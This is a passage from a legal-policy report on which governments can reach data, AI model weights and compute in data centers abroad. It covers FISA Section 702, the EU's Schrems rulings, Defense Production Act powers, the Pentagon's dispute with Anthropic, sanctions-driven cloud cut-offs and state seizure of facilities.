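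The GDPR covers the personal data in the German manufacturer's files, such as staff records, but not its machine designs. The EU Data Act restricts foreign governments' access to non-personal data, but only if the data is in the EU, so it does not protect the designs the manufacturer stores in Malaysia. The Act permits some transfers in response to foreign police demands if the foreign legal system requires specific, proportionate orders and lets the company challenge them in court, though Propp describes it as barring such transfers. He finds that the Act has not been notably effective in practice.

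China's rule is stricter. Article 36 of its Data Security Law of 2021 forbids organizations and individuals in China from giving foreign courts or police any data stored in the country, even harmless data, without official approval. Fines can reach 5 million yuan (about $700,000) in serious cases, and the authorities can also close the business. But the article covers only data stored in China, so it would not stop the American parent from handing over files that the Chinese developer keeps in Malaysia.

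When two countries' laws conflict, a company tends to obey the country that can punish it more. An American cloud company that defies a federal judge faces daily fines at home, whereas no European regulator is known to have fined a provider for obeying an American warrant. OVHcloud, which has its headquarters and most of its staff in France, had a stronger reason to obey French law, and it now faces criminal charges in Canada as a result.

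### How often companies disclose foreign customers' files

Providers' transparency reports suggest that American police rarely compel cloud companies to hand over foreign businesses' files. Amazon Web Services says that since it began publishing the figure in 2020, no demand has led it to give the US government content that a business or government customer stored outside the United States. Microsoft has usually reported at most a handful of such cases every six months for large business customers based abroad. Warrants for consumers' data are more common. Around 2019, Microsoft was receiving roughly a hundred American warrants every six months for consumer content stored in other countries.

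The numbers are low partly because the Justice Department has advised prosecutors since 2017 to ask a business itself for its data where possible, rather than its cloud provider. Most criminal cases also concern individuals, and evidence about them is more likely to be in an email account than on a company's rented servers.

The companies report these figures themselves, and the figures count demands that led to disclosure, not the amount of data disclosed. They also depend on the current policies of American prosecutors. A German manufacturer can reasonably conclude that a warrant for its files is unlikely in any given year, but a government choosing where to keep its tax records for decades has to consider what a future American administration might do.

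### Whether data has a meaningful location

The judges in the Microsoft case treated the server's location in Dublin as decisive, whereas Congress made location almost irrelevant. Legal scholars disagree about which approach makes more sense. Jennifer Daskal argued in *The Un-Territoriality of Data* (2015) that location is a poor basis for legal rights over data because data differs from physical evidence. It can cross borders instantly, and a provider can split or copy it. Users often don't know where their data is and, unlike someone who keeps a gun in a Dublin house, may have done no more to choose the location than tick a box.

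Andrew Keane Woods replied in *Against Data Exceptionalism* (2016) that the law has handled similar assets for centuries. Debts and bank deposits are also intangible and easy to move, and courts decide which country's law applies to them without a new theory of territory. Data is always stored on a physical machine, which a government can seize. Woods thinks the difficulty is that several states have legitimate claims to the same data, so judges need to weigh those claims and sometimes defer to another state.

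Woods is probably right that data is less unusual than it seems, but this does little to justify the Microsoft ruling. A rule based on the server's location works badly when a provider splits a file across several countries or accepts the user's stated location without checking it. The court's best reply was that investigators can find out where a server is, while they may not know who owns an anonymous account or where that person lives. But when the customer is a business that has signed a contract and chosen a region, investigators will usually know who it is and where it is based.

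Both scholars would consider the customer's ties to each country and the governments' interests as well as the server's location. By that standard, Germany has a better claim to a say over the manufacturer's files than Malaysia does, but American law gives judges no special duty to consider either country's claim.

Daskal's argument is much weaker for compute than for data. Microsoft could have copied the emails from Dublin to Washington State without anyone in Ireland noticing, but a thousand H200 chips have to be physically moved, which takes trucks, customs papers and often a licence.

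## Intelligence agencies' access to data centers

Intelligence agencies look for information about foreign governments, weapons programs and terrorist groups, often before anyone has committed a crime, unlike police, who need a particular crime to investigate before they can get a warrant. Several countries let these agencies secretly demand such information from cloud companies. The best-known of these powers is Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA). It expired in June 2026, but companies must keep complying with existing orders until March 2027.

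### How Section 702 works

FISA originally required officials to get a separate court order for each target by showing probable cause that the target was a foreign power or its agent. The Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025) explains that Congress added Section 702 in 2008, after the Bush administration complained that individual orders took too many resources and left an intelligence gap.

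Under Section 702, the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence send a *certification* to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which works in secret. The certification sets out how agencies will choose targets and how they will handle and search what they collect. If the court finds these procedures lawful, it approves the program for up to a year, but it does not approve individual targets. The government then sends *directives* ordering communications companies to help. Analysts pick the targets and their *selectors*, such as email addresses or phone numbers, and the companies hand over the matching communications.

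A target must be a foreigner whom the agencies reasonably believe to be outside the United States, and the purpose must be to obtain "foreign intelligence information". That term covers information about attacks, spying and the spread of weapons of mass destruction, but also anything about a foreign power or territory that relates to US security or foreign policy. The agencies had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), which cites official statistics.

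The German manufacturer with files in the hypothetical Malaysian data center could become a target even if no one suspected it of a crime. It might be targeted just because its files could show which machine tools Iran was buying for its missile program. The manufacturer would normally never find out, but the operator's US parent could challenge the directive before the surveillance court. If the parent lost and still refused to comply, the court could hold it in contempt.

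It is less clear how much the location of the files matters. The Congressional Research Service describes Section 702 as collection from communications systems inside the United States, which might exclude files that stay in Malaysia. But Stephen Vladeck, an American law professor, argued in a 2021 opinion for German data protection authorities that a company under US jurisdiction might have to hand over data it holds abroad. American agencies can also spy abroad under Executive Order 12333 without a court's approval, though they cannot use the order to force a company to help.

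### Which companies have to help

Until 2024, Section 702 covered phone companies, email services, companies that rented storage or processing to the public, and other communications companies with access to people's messages. In 2022, a company whose name is still secret objected to part of a Section 702 directive. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse reports that the surveillance court agreed with the company, finding that it neither provided a communications service nor had access to communications. An appeals court upheld the decision in 2023. That August, the government published redacted versions of both opinions alongside the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Release of 2022 FISC Opinion and Order* (2023).

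The Brennan Center, a civil liberties group, cites a *New York Times* report that the case concerned data centers for cloud computing. The law already covered companies that rented storage or processing to the public, so this company may have housed machines for others without running them, as a colocation provider does. This is a guess, because the type of company is classified.

Congress responded in April 2024 by adding any other service provider with access to equipment that "is being or may be used to transmit or store" communications. It exempted homes, restaurants, community facilities and public accommodations such as hotels. The change would probably cover a colocation landlord in Virginia, even though the landlord cannot open its customers' files. The CLOUD Act probably does not cover such a landlord, so a building's owner may matter more to intelligence agencies than to prosecutors.

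Critics say the new definition covers far more than data centers, since most businesses have equipment that carries or stores messages. More than 20 organizations warned that it could let the National Security Agency (NSA), the main US agency for electronic spying, "compel almost any US business to assist", according to EPIC's *Wired* (2024). The Brennan Center adds that many businesses could not separate one target's messages from everyone else's and might have to let NSA staff use their equipment directly. This is a particular concern with a colocation landlord, because physical access is almost the only help it can offer.

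Officials called the change a technical fix, according to NCJA's *Privacy advocates dispute data center provision in wiretap bill*. The Justice Department promised in 2024 to use it only for the type of company in the court case and to report that use to Congress. Senator Mark Warner, then chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, promised to narrow the wording later, but Congress had not done so by the time the law expired.

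The critics are right about the law's wording, although there is no public evidence that the government has used it against ordinary businesses. Secrecy makes the government's promise hard to check, and a later administration could abandon it. Congress could have named data centers in the law. The Brennan Center says the administration chose vaguer wording to hide what kind of company was involved, which is a poor reason to give the agencies power over so many other businesses.

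### The lapse of June 2026

Section 702 was due to expire on 20 April 2026. The Washington Times (2026) reports that Congress passed two short extensions and the Senate declined to take up a three-year renewal from the House. CBS News' *Senate fails to extend FISA surveillance program as deadline nears* (2026) reports that a last attempt failed on 5 June, when seven Republican senators joined the Democrats in a procedural vote. The law expired a week later.

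The main dispute was about Americans' messages, which the agencies also collect when Americans communicate with foreign targets. The FBI can search this material for an American's messages without a warrant, and many members of both parties want to require one. The law then lost much of its Democratic support because President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a loyalist mortgage official, as temporary head of national intelligence, according to Sledge (2026) in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*.

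Collection has continued because the court had approved a new certification in March. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that existing authorizations and directives remain valid until they expire, and that companies that comply keep their protection from lawsuits. Sledge gives the final date as 17 March 2027. When an earlier surveillance law expired in 2008, the court ruled that it could still enforce directives issued before then.

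A data center operator that receives its first directive this winter might have a better case. The transition rules preserve existing directives, and the operator could argue that the rules do not allow new ones. The government would reply that the court's authorization also survives and includes the power to issue new directives. McDaniel (2026) reports in *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* that people on all sides of the debate expect challenges to fail ultimately, but some lawmakers worry that companies could stop providing intelligence while a case was pending.

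If Congress does nothing before 17 March, the agencies will generally need a court order for each target whose communications they want from an American provider. They would have to show probable cause that the German manufacturer was a foreign power or its agent, which is hard with an ordinary company. Two Republican committee chairmen have asked the administration to prepare an executive order to fill the gap if necessary. Such an order could expand spying abroad, but without a statute it probably could not compel a company to cooperate.

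Supporters of Section 702 want to renew it before Democrats take control of Congress in January. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports a Republican plan to attach the renewal to the annual defense bill. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, also wants to act before January because he expects a "very different 702" afterward. *Lawmakers Warn Against Warrantless Spying Powers Attached to Any Must-Pass Bills* (Common Dreams, 7 December 2026) reports that dozens of House members from both parties want a separate vote.

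One pending bill would renew the law unchanged, and another would require warrants for searches about Americans and narrow the definition of a provider. The warrant requirement would protect only Americans, so it would not help the German manufacturer. A narrower definition would help some foreign customers, but not those of a large American cloud company, which Section 702 already covered before 2024.

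### British notices and the Apple dispute

Britain's Investigatory Powers Act of 2016 lets the Home Secretary issue a *technical capability notice*, which requires a communications company to build or keep the means of responding to surveillance warrants. The notice can require the company to be able to remove encryption that the company itself applied. The company generally may not reveal that it has received a notice.

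A senior judge has to approve each notice, and the agencies still need a separate warrant to obtain anyone's data. The company can ask the Home Secretary to review the notice, and the Home Secretary takes advice from technical experts and a judge. Since Parliament amended the law in 2024, the company cannot make changes during the review that would reduce the government's access.

In February 2025 the *Washington Post* reported that Apple had received such a notice concerning Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting that encrypts a customer's cloud backups so that Apple cannot read them. The notice reportedly applied to customers worldwide. Apple stopped offering the setting to new British users and challenged the notice before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance. That April, the tribunal rejected the government's request to keep even the basic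 facts of the case secret.

American officials objected to the notice, and in August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, said that Britain had agreed to drop it. But the *Financial Times* reported in October that the Home Office had issued a new notice, limited to British users' data. At the end of 2025, the dispute was unresolved and the setting was still unavailable to new British users. American pressure seems to have protected Apple's customers outside Britain, but not those in Britain, who lost an encryption option because of their own government.

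### China's duty to assist intelligence work

Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires all organizations and citizens to "support, assist and cooperate with" state intelligence work and to keep what they learn about it secret. The Data Security Law adds a duty to cooperate when police or state security agencies collect data for national security. It requires "strict approval procedures", but officials in the state's security apparatus give the approval, not an independent court.

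Lawyers disagree about how far these duties extend. In a 2018 opinion commissioned by Huawei, the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun concluded that the law did not allow the government to make the company put back doors in its equipment. Donald Clarke, an American scholar of Chinese law, replied that the limits in the text mattered little, because a company could not rely on Chinese courts to enforce them against the security agencies. Clarke's argument is stronger than the common claim that Article 7 itself is extraordinary, because Section 702 and the British notices also require secret cooperation. Apple, however, could take its case to a tribunal, which ruled against the government on secrecy.

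The three powers would apply to the Malaysian data center in different ways:

| Power | Location or company | Who could receive an order | Independent check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 702 | Both: a provider under US jurisdiction and a foreign target abroad | The operator's US parent | A court approves the yearly procedures |
| British notice | Mainly the company: it must serve people in Britain or run a system there | The US parent, if it has British customers | A judge approves the notice and, usually, each warrant |
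| Chinese law | Both: Chinese companies and citizens, and operations in China | The Chinese developer | None comparable |

The Chinese government would have little legal power to obtain the German manufacturer's files, because neither the operator nor its parent is Chinese. It would have more if the manufacturer moved the files to one of Alibaba's data centers in Malaysia.

### The Schrems rulings and data transfers to the United States

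European courts have objected much more to Section 702 than to American police warrants. EU law generally lets a company send personal data abroad only if the data will have protection "essentially equivalent" to what it has in Europe. A police warrant comes close to European practice, because a judge approves it for a particular investigation. Under Section 702, no judge approves the individual targets, and a foreigner has very little chance of contesting the surveillance in an American court.

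Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, complained in 2013 that Facebook was sending his data to a country where the NSA could obtain it. In 2015 the EU's Court of Justice struck down Safe Harbour, the arrangement that allowed such transfers. In 2020 it also struck down the replacement, Privacy Shield. The court found that Section 702 did not limit surveillance of foreigners to what was strictly necessary and gave them no effective way to enforce their rights.

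President Biden responded in 2022 with Executive Order 14086, which limits surveillance to what is necessary and proportionate for listed purposes. It also lets Europeans complain to a civil liberties official and then to a new Data Protection Review Court, which can order agencies to delete data. The complainant never learns whether any surveillance took place. The European Commission accepted these changes in July 2023 and approved the current arrangement, the EU-US Data Privacy Framework.

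Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul the EU-US Data Privacy Framework. He argued that the US Data Protection Review Court was not independent, because the US executive branch had created it and the Attorney General appoints its judges. The General Court rejected his case in September 2025, partly because the judges can be removed only for cause. He appealed to the Court of Justice, where the case is pending.

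The General Court considered the facts as of July 2023, and several have changed since. Congress widened the definition of a provider in 2024. In January 2025 Trump removed three members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, leaving it without enough members to make most decisions. The Commission had relied on the board to check whether the new safeguards worked. These events may not affect Latombe's appeal, but they would help a new challenger, and the Commission can suspend or repeal the framework itself.

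If Section 702 ends in March 2027, the framework might be easier to defend, because the agencies would need individual orders to collect most communications through American companies. But spying abroad under Executive Order 12333 would continue, and a president can revoke Biden's safeguards without Congress's approval.

American officials have long complained of a double standard, because EU law does not cover everything that European intelligence agencies do. The complaint has merit where those agencies tap cables themselves. But the Court of Justice has objected to European as well as American surveillance, and has limited European governments' power to make phone and internet companies keep or hand over data in bulk.

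European authorities also apply the test to surveillance by countries other than the United States. In May 2025 Ireland's data protection regulator fined TikTok €530 million, mostly because staff in China could open European users' data remotely and the company had not shown that the data had equivalent protection. The decision concerned remote access from China, so storing the data in Europe would not have been enough. TikTok appealed.

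France's highest administrative court considered a similar problem in 2020, when Microsoft was hosting French health records in the Netherlands. The judge could not rule out that American intelligence agencies would demand the records from Microsoft, but let the project continue with extra precautions because it was useful during the pandemic. The EU-US framework alone would not be enough for the German manufacturer's staff records in Malaysia. The company would probably need standard data protection clauses in its contract, and would have to consider Malaysian law and American powers over the operator.

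### Prompts, outputs and model weights

No published ruling decides whether Section 702 covers AI work in a data center. The case for coverage is strongest for *prompts*, the questions and documents that people give an AI model, and for the model's answers. A company that runs a chatbot for the public provides processing over a network, which was enough to make it a covered provider even before 2024. If it saves a conversation under a customer's email address, an analyst can use that address as a selector. *Testimony of Elizabeth Goitein* (2026) describes Section 702 as covering "communications and other personal information". Apple says FISA orders can require photos and device backups, and saved conversations seem no harder to include.

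A company could object that a prompt is an instruction to a machine and not a communication with anyone, but this objection seems weak for conversations that the provider stores, since the law already covers data processing as well as messaging. In 2024 Congress banned agencies from using Section 702 to collect communications that merely mention a target, so they could not use it to search all of a chatbot's conversations for the name of a Chinese general.

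It is less clear whether the law covers a model's weights. Suppose American agencies want the weights that the Chinese developer stores in Malaysia. The developer is a foreign company outside the United States, so it can be a target. If the model might help China's armed forces, the weights could plausibly count as foreign intelligence information, because they would show what the model can do. Agencies could argue that the developer sent the files to its cloud account electronically, just as people upload photos. The developer could reply that a law about communications was never meant to let the government copy an industrial product, but it would probably never get the chance, because it would not know about the directive.

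A model's weights are also unusually valuable to a spy, because one complete copy would let an agency run and test the model on its own machines, whereas emails about the model might give only hints. Executive Order 14086 allows agencies to collect foreign trade secrets to protect national security, but not to give American companies a competitive advantage. An agency could therefore copy a foreign model's weights to study a military threat, but could not pass them to OpenAI to improve its products.

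The developer's work may be harder to obtain while the chips are running. If the developer rents bare machines and uses its own software, the operator has no saved conversations to search and might have to copy data from the machines' memory. A directive can require technical help, but no published ruling decides whether that includes tapping a training run. The surveillance court has approved new techniques in secret before. In one case it considered whether the information could come from a covered provider, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Release of Two FISC Decisions Authorizing Novel Intelligence Collection*. The court could already have settled some of these questions without the public knowing.

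British law defines communications services broadly enough that an AI company with British users might receive a notice, but no public case has tested this. Chinese law leaves less doubt, because the duty to assist does not depend on the type of data or service. In early 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek said in its privacy policy that it stored users' information in China. That June, Berlin's data protection commissioner reported its app to Apple and Google as unlawful because the company had not shown that German users' data, including their chatbot conversations, had equivalent protection in China.

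## State power to take over, cut off or attack computing capacity

Police and intelligence agencies copy a customer's data without interrupting the customer's work. Governments can also target the computing capacity itself. They can order an operator to work for them, force it to cut off a customer, or seize or bomb its data center. All of these except seizure have come up since the start of 2025, in disputes involving Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon.

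### Priority orders under the Defense Production Act

In the United States, the main power to command companies is Title I of the Defense Production Act, which lets the president give them orders. Willful disobedience is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison. The fine is trivial for a company the size of Amazon, so the prison term is the more serious threat, and it falls on managers. The April 2026 energy determinations relied on Title III, under which the government pays companies to expand production. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reports that the money has gone to projects such as a gas pipeline and coal plants.

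The president can put a government contract ahead of a company's other work, which officials call *rating* the order, and can make a company accept a contract it does not want. He can also decide who gets how much of particular materials, services and facilities (*allocating* them), as the government did with aluminum and copper during the Korean War. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that agencies regularly use priority orders, including for software and IT services. The broader powers are largely untested, although the government used them during the pandemic to redirect medical supplies.

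Cloud capacity fits the Act fairly well, because operators already sell GPU time as a service. The Pentagon also has a cloud contract with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, according to Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*. If it rated an order for 10,000 GPUs under that contract, the operator would have to supply them first. Spare capacity is scarce, so some commercial customer would probably have to wait. The government's case gets weaker as its demands move away from services that companies already sell:

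| Order to a cloud or AI company | Likely legal footing under Title I |
|---|---|
| Run the Pentagon's work first, under an existing contract | Strong, and close to routine |
| Accept a new contract for GPUs of a kind the company already rents out | Fairly strong |
| Reserve half of all its GPUs for defense | Broad wording in the Act, but little precedent |
| Supply an AI model without the usual limits on its use | Contested |
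| Retrain the model to remove its safeguards | Weak |

To reserve GPUs on that scale, the president would probably have to find that the material is scarce and essential to national defense, and that the government cannot otherwise meet defense needs without seriously disrupting the civilian market. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes both findings. The current shortage of compute would make them easier to defend.

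The Act probably does not reach machines abroad, because courts presume that American statutes do not apply there. But an order to the hypothetical Malaysian operator's US parent could still affect customers in Malaysia. The parent might make room for the Pentagon in Virginia by moving commercial customers' work to Malaysia, where those customers would compete with the German manufacturer and the Chinese developer for machines. A foreign company with a data center in Virginia would have to obey a rated order just as an American company would. The power to command computing capacity therefore depends mainly on where the machines are, and most of the world's AI compute is in the United States.

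Most of the Act's powers may soon lapse. They were due to expire on 30 September 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), a draft section of a stopgap funding bill, moved the date to 11 December, and GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports that the bill became law in early September. When the Act lapsed for some weeks in 2025, the law firm Haynes Boone advised that agencies could not award new rated contracts but could arguably still place rated orders under existing rated contracts.

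A House bill, H.R. 7688, would renew the Act until 2031 and limit priority orders to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. The limit may restrain the president less than it seems to, because he declares the national emergencies himself.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In February 2026 the Pentagon came close to testing whether Title I covers AI models. According to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for "all lawful purposes", while Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon had accepted these limits in its contract. On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, until that Friday to drop them and threatened to use the Act if he refused.

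Hegseth could have demanded that Anthropic remove the limits from its contract. This would leave the model unchanged, so the government could argue that it was buying the same product on different terms. Anthropic could reply that an unrestricted Claude is a product it doesn't sell to anyone. Regulations under the Defense Production Act let a company reject a rated order for an item it does not supply, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the Act's allocation power slightly favors the government.

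An order to retrain Claude without its safeguards would be much harder to defend, because a retrained model looks like a new product. It would also raise the unsettled question of whether the constitutional right to free speech covers how a company trains a model. An expert quoted in Air Force Times' *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* said that either demand would be unprecedented.

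On 27 February and 3 March, Hegseth and President Trump instead designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, told federal agencies to stop using its products and banned defense contractors from doing any business with it, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Rozenshtein had pointed out that it is hard to call a company a security risk while also claiming that the country cannot defend itself without its product. Hegseth planned to keep Claude in military systems for up to six months, and the armed forces reportedly continued to use it in the war with Iran.

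The ban on contractors could have deprived Anthropic of its compute as well as its customers. Amazon, which built the New Carlisle data center for Anthropic, is a defense contractor. The Justice Department later gave a much narrower reading. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, it assured the California court that the designation would apply only where Anthropic was a formal subcontractor on a Pentagon project. Under that reading, Amazon could keep supplying Anthropic.

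Two courts have reached opposite results on the Pentagon's designations of Anthropic as a risk, partly because the Pentagon used two statutes. In August 2026 the California court ruled against the designation under section 3252 of the military procurement laws and called the government's record "slim". The government responded that its designation under section 4713 of a separate law was a distinct action, according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026).

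On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld that second designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas's opinion treated balancing the risks of new technology as the defense secretary's responsibility (Krumins and Ligon, 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The majority found "ample support" for the designation (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Judge Karen Henderson dissented over the statute's definition of a supply chain risk.

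On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018, but that is a small sample for a forecast.

Neither ruling settles whether the government could commandeer a model or a data center. The government made the designations using its power as a customer, which does not depend on where any machine is. The appeals court majority accepted that Anthropic was a risk because it could influence its models. An American cloud company has at least as much influence over the machines it rents out, so a foreign government could use the same argument to exclude Amazon or Microsoft.

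### The International Criminal Court's email

Cutting off a customer takes much less effort than taking over a data center. Under US sanctions law, the president can forbid Americans and American companies from providing services to a named person. A cloud company can comply in minutes by disabling an account. Export controls work more slowly, because the Bureau of Industry and Security mostly has to wait for the next order of chips.

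On 6 February 2025 Trump issued an order that led to sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague. The court had issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and his former defense minister. According to *Life under sanctions*, the Associated Press reported in May 2025 that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email and moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service. heise online's *Criminal Court* described the court as virtually paralyzed and quoted critics who said Europe urgently needed alternatives.

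Microsoft disputes part of this. Its president, Brad Smith, said its actions "did not in any way involve the cessation of services to the ICC". heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court* notes that his statement left it unclear who had disconnected Khan. According to Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*, the company later apologized to a British parliamentary committee for an inaccuracy in the evidence it had given, but maintained that the court made the decisions about users' access. Satariano and Smialek (2025) reported that Microsoft suspended the account in consultation with the court and has since changed its policy.

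Both versions of events can be largely true. Microsoft kept serving the court while one official lost his email account. That loss can hardly have paralyzed the whole court, although the sanctions caused it other problems. Who disabled the account matters much more for judging Microsoft's conduct than for judging American power. If the court disconnected its own prosecutor to keep its provider from breaking US law, the sanction still led to the loss of his account. The United States later sanctioned several judges too. Scottish Legal News' *ICC to ditch Microsoft following US sanctions* reports that the court decided to replace its Microsoft software.

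The effect of US sanctions on the Malaysian data center would depend partly on the operator's legal form. Most US sanctions bind American companies and their foreign branches but not subsidiaries registered abroad, with Iran and Cuba as the main exceptions. If Washington sanctioned the Chinese developer, a Malaysian subsidiary might lawfully keep it as a tenant, but the parent's American staff could not help. A subsidiary that depends on headquarters for its software and administrators would therefore probably have to end the rental.

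### Nayara Energy and cut-offs without an American order

On 18 July 2025 the EU sanctioned Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner in which Russia's Rosneft holds 49.13%. Microsoft, an American company, suspended its services to Nayara within days, in response to sanctions that neither company's home government had imposed. Staff lost Outlook and Teams and turned to Rediff, an Indian email provider, according to Outlook Business' *Microsoft Suspends Services to Russia-Backed Nayara, Firm Turns to India's Rediff*. In a statement carried by The Week's *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court* (2025), Nayara complained that it could not reach its own data, although it had fully paid for its licences.

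Nayara also had to scale back operations at its refinery, but not because of Microsoft. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) attributes the cut to a shortage of fuel storage and to shipowners who wanted to end their contracts.

Nayara argued that neither Indian nor American law justified Microsoft's suspension of service. WorldECR's *EU-sanctioned Indian refiner sues Microsoft over service suspension* (2025) quotes Nayara accusing Microsoft of "corporate overreach" based on Microsoft's own reading of the EU's rules. EU sanctions bind non-EU companies only for business done at least partly in the EU. Microsoft does a great deal of business there and may have preferred to be cautious.

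The refiner, Nayara, asked the Delhi High Court for help under India's arbitration law. Microsoft restored the services two days after the court issued a notice and before the scheduled hearing, as WorldECR (2025) reports. Nayara described the outcome as a decision in its favor. But the court closed the case after Microsoft had restored the services, so it never had to decide whether an Indian contract prevails over European sanctions. Microsoft said that it was committed to all its customers in India and was holding discussions with the EU, according to Free Press Journal's *Microsoft Restores Services To Nayara, Lawsuit Disposed Of*.

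Providers can also cut off customers on their own initiative. In autumn 2025, Microsoft stopped providing some cloud services to Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit. Just Security reports that the Israeli military had stored intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud in the Netherlands. Microsoft was enforcing its own terms of service, as Anthropic tried to do with the Pentagon, though a company takes a bigger risk when it does this to its home government.

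In these cases, the operator's nationality and business interests mattered more than the location of its machines. The customer's own government can push back if the provider has something to lose in that country, as Microsoft did in India. According to Fortune, Microsoft has promised to contest in court any government's order to suspend its cloud operations in Europe. This does not commit Microsoft to disobeying such an order, and sanctions on one customer might not count as one.

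### Seizure by the host state

A host government can seize a data center without the operator's help, because it has police there. International law generally allows a state to take foreign-owned property for a public purpose, as long as it pays compensation and does not discriminate.

Governments have recently taken control of foreign-owned businesses, although there is no well-known case of a government seizing a large AI data center. In 2023 Russia put the local operations of Danone and Carlsberg under state management. In September 2025 the Dutch government used a 1952 law to give itself power over major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker. China then blocked exports from Nexperia's factory in China, and the Dutch suspended their order in November. A government could take control of a data center company in the same way, without physically seizing the building, but it would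 have to consider how the owner's home state could retaliate.

The United States government has limited power to take over computing capacity. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills without authority from Congress. The original Defense Production Act let the government requisition property, but Congress allowed that power to expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. Federal agencies can still force a sale through the courts if Congress has authorized the purchase.

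A foreign owner's main legal protection is an investment treaty, which lets it claim compensation from the host government before an international tribunal. WilmerHale's *Data Centers in Dispute* (2026) treats such claims as one of the two main kinds of dispute in the current building boom. Wolters Kluwer's *Turning up the Heat on Tech Investors* explains that treaties cover both outright takings and *indirect expropriation*, in which restrictions effectively deprive an owner of its investment. A government might therefore owe compensation for permanently cutting off a data center's electricity, even if it never seized the building. The law firm Quinn Emanuel says treaties may also protect loans, leases, permits and rights to a grid connection.

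This protection is patchy. The United States, for example, has no investment treaty with Malaysia. The Malaysian data center's parent could hold its Malaysian subsidiary through a company in a country that does, but White & Case's *Server wars* warns that it must have this arrangement in place before its problems with the government begin.

Germany does have a treaty with Malaysia, but the German manufacturer would probably gain nothing from it. A claimant must show that it made an investment in the host country, which usually means a contribution that involves risk and lasts for some time. BIICL, a British legal research institute, says a data center may qualify. Renting storage in one by the month probably would not qualify.

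The host government would also have a defense. White & Case's *National security implications in ISDS vis-à-vis AI regulation* notes that tribunals consider whether a treaty lets the host limit investors' rights in order to protect its essential security. This defense becomes easier to make the more often governments describe compute as vital to national power. An owner that wins normally gets money, often several years later. By then the host will have used the seized chips while they were most valuable, and newer chips will have overtaken them.

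### Remote shutdown and model weights

The operator may be able to act faster than any tribunal. Its headquarters can remotely close accounts, stop the machines and delete the keys that unlock stored files. This works only while the site is connected to outside networks, so a well-prepared government would cut the fibre cables first. Local staff could still shut the machines down by hand, at the risk of arrest.

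Remote shutdown does little to protect chips from a government that seizes them, because its engineers can try to erase the servers and install their own software. Nvidia said in August 2025 that its chips contain no kill switches. By contrast, Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML could remotely disable its most advanced chipmaking machines in Taiwan if China invaded. Those machines also need constant maintenance by the supplier, whereas a GPU can run for years without it.

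The United States could still punish a seizure. BIS could not get the chips back, but it could refuse to license any more for Malaysia.

A fast shutdown might determine whether officials who seize a data center also get usable model weights. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte and fits on a single drive. Operators usually encrypt stored weights, so a seized drive would be useless without the key. But a running model needs its weights in the chips' memory, often in readable form. Cutting the power erases that copy, but if officials have already copied the weights, the developer has no way to take them back, and a tribunal would struggle to put a price on the loss.

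A data center's location determines who can seize it. The owner's nationality affects what happens after a seizure, including whether the owner has a claim under a treaty and how its home government retaliates.

### The Iranian strikes of March 2026

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran, which responded with drones and missiles across the Gulf. Before sunrise on 1 March, Iranian Shahed drones directly hit two Amazon Web Services data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and debris from a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain, according to WiredGov's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* (2026). Some reports, such as Kahn (2026), count all three as struck. Amazon confirmed two direct hits and one near miss in its updates, as reported in Capacity's *Data centres in the line of fire* (2026).

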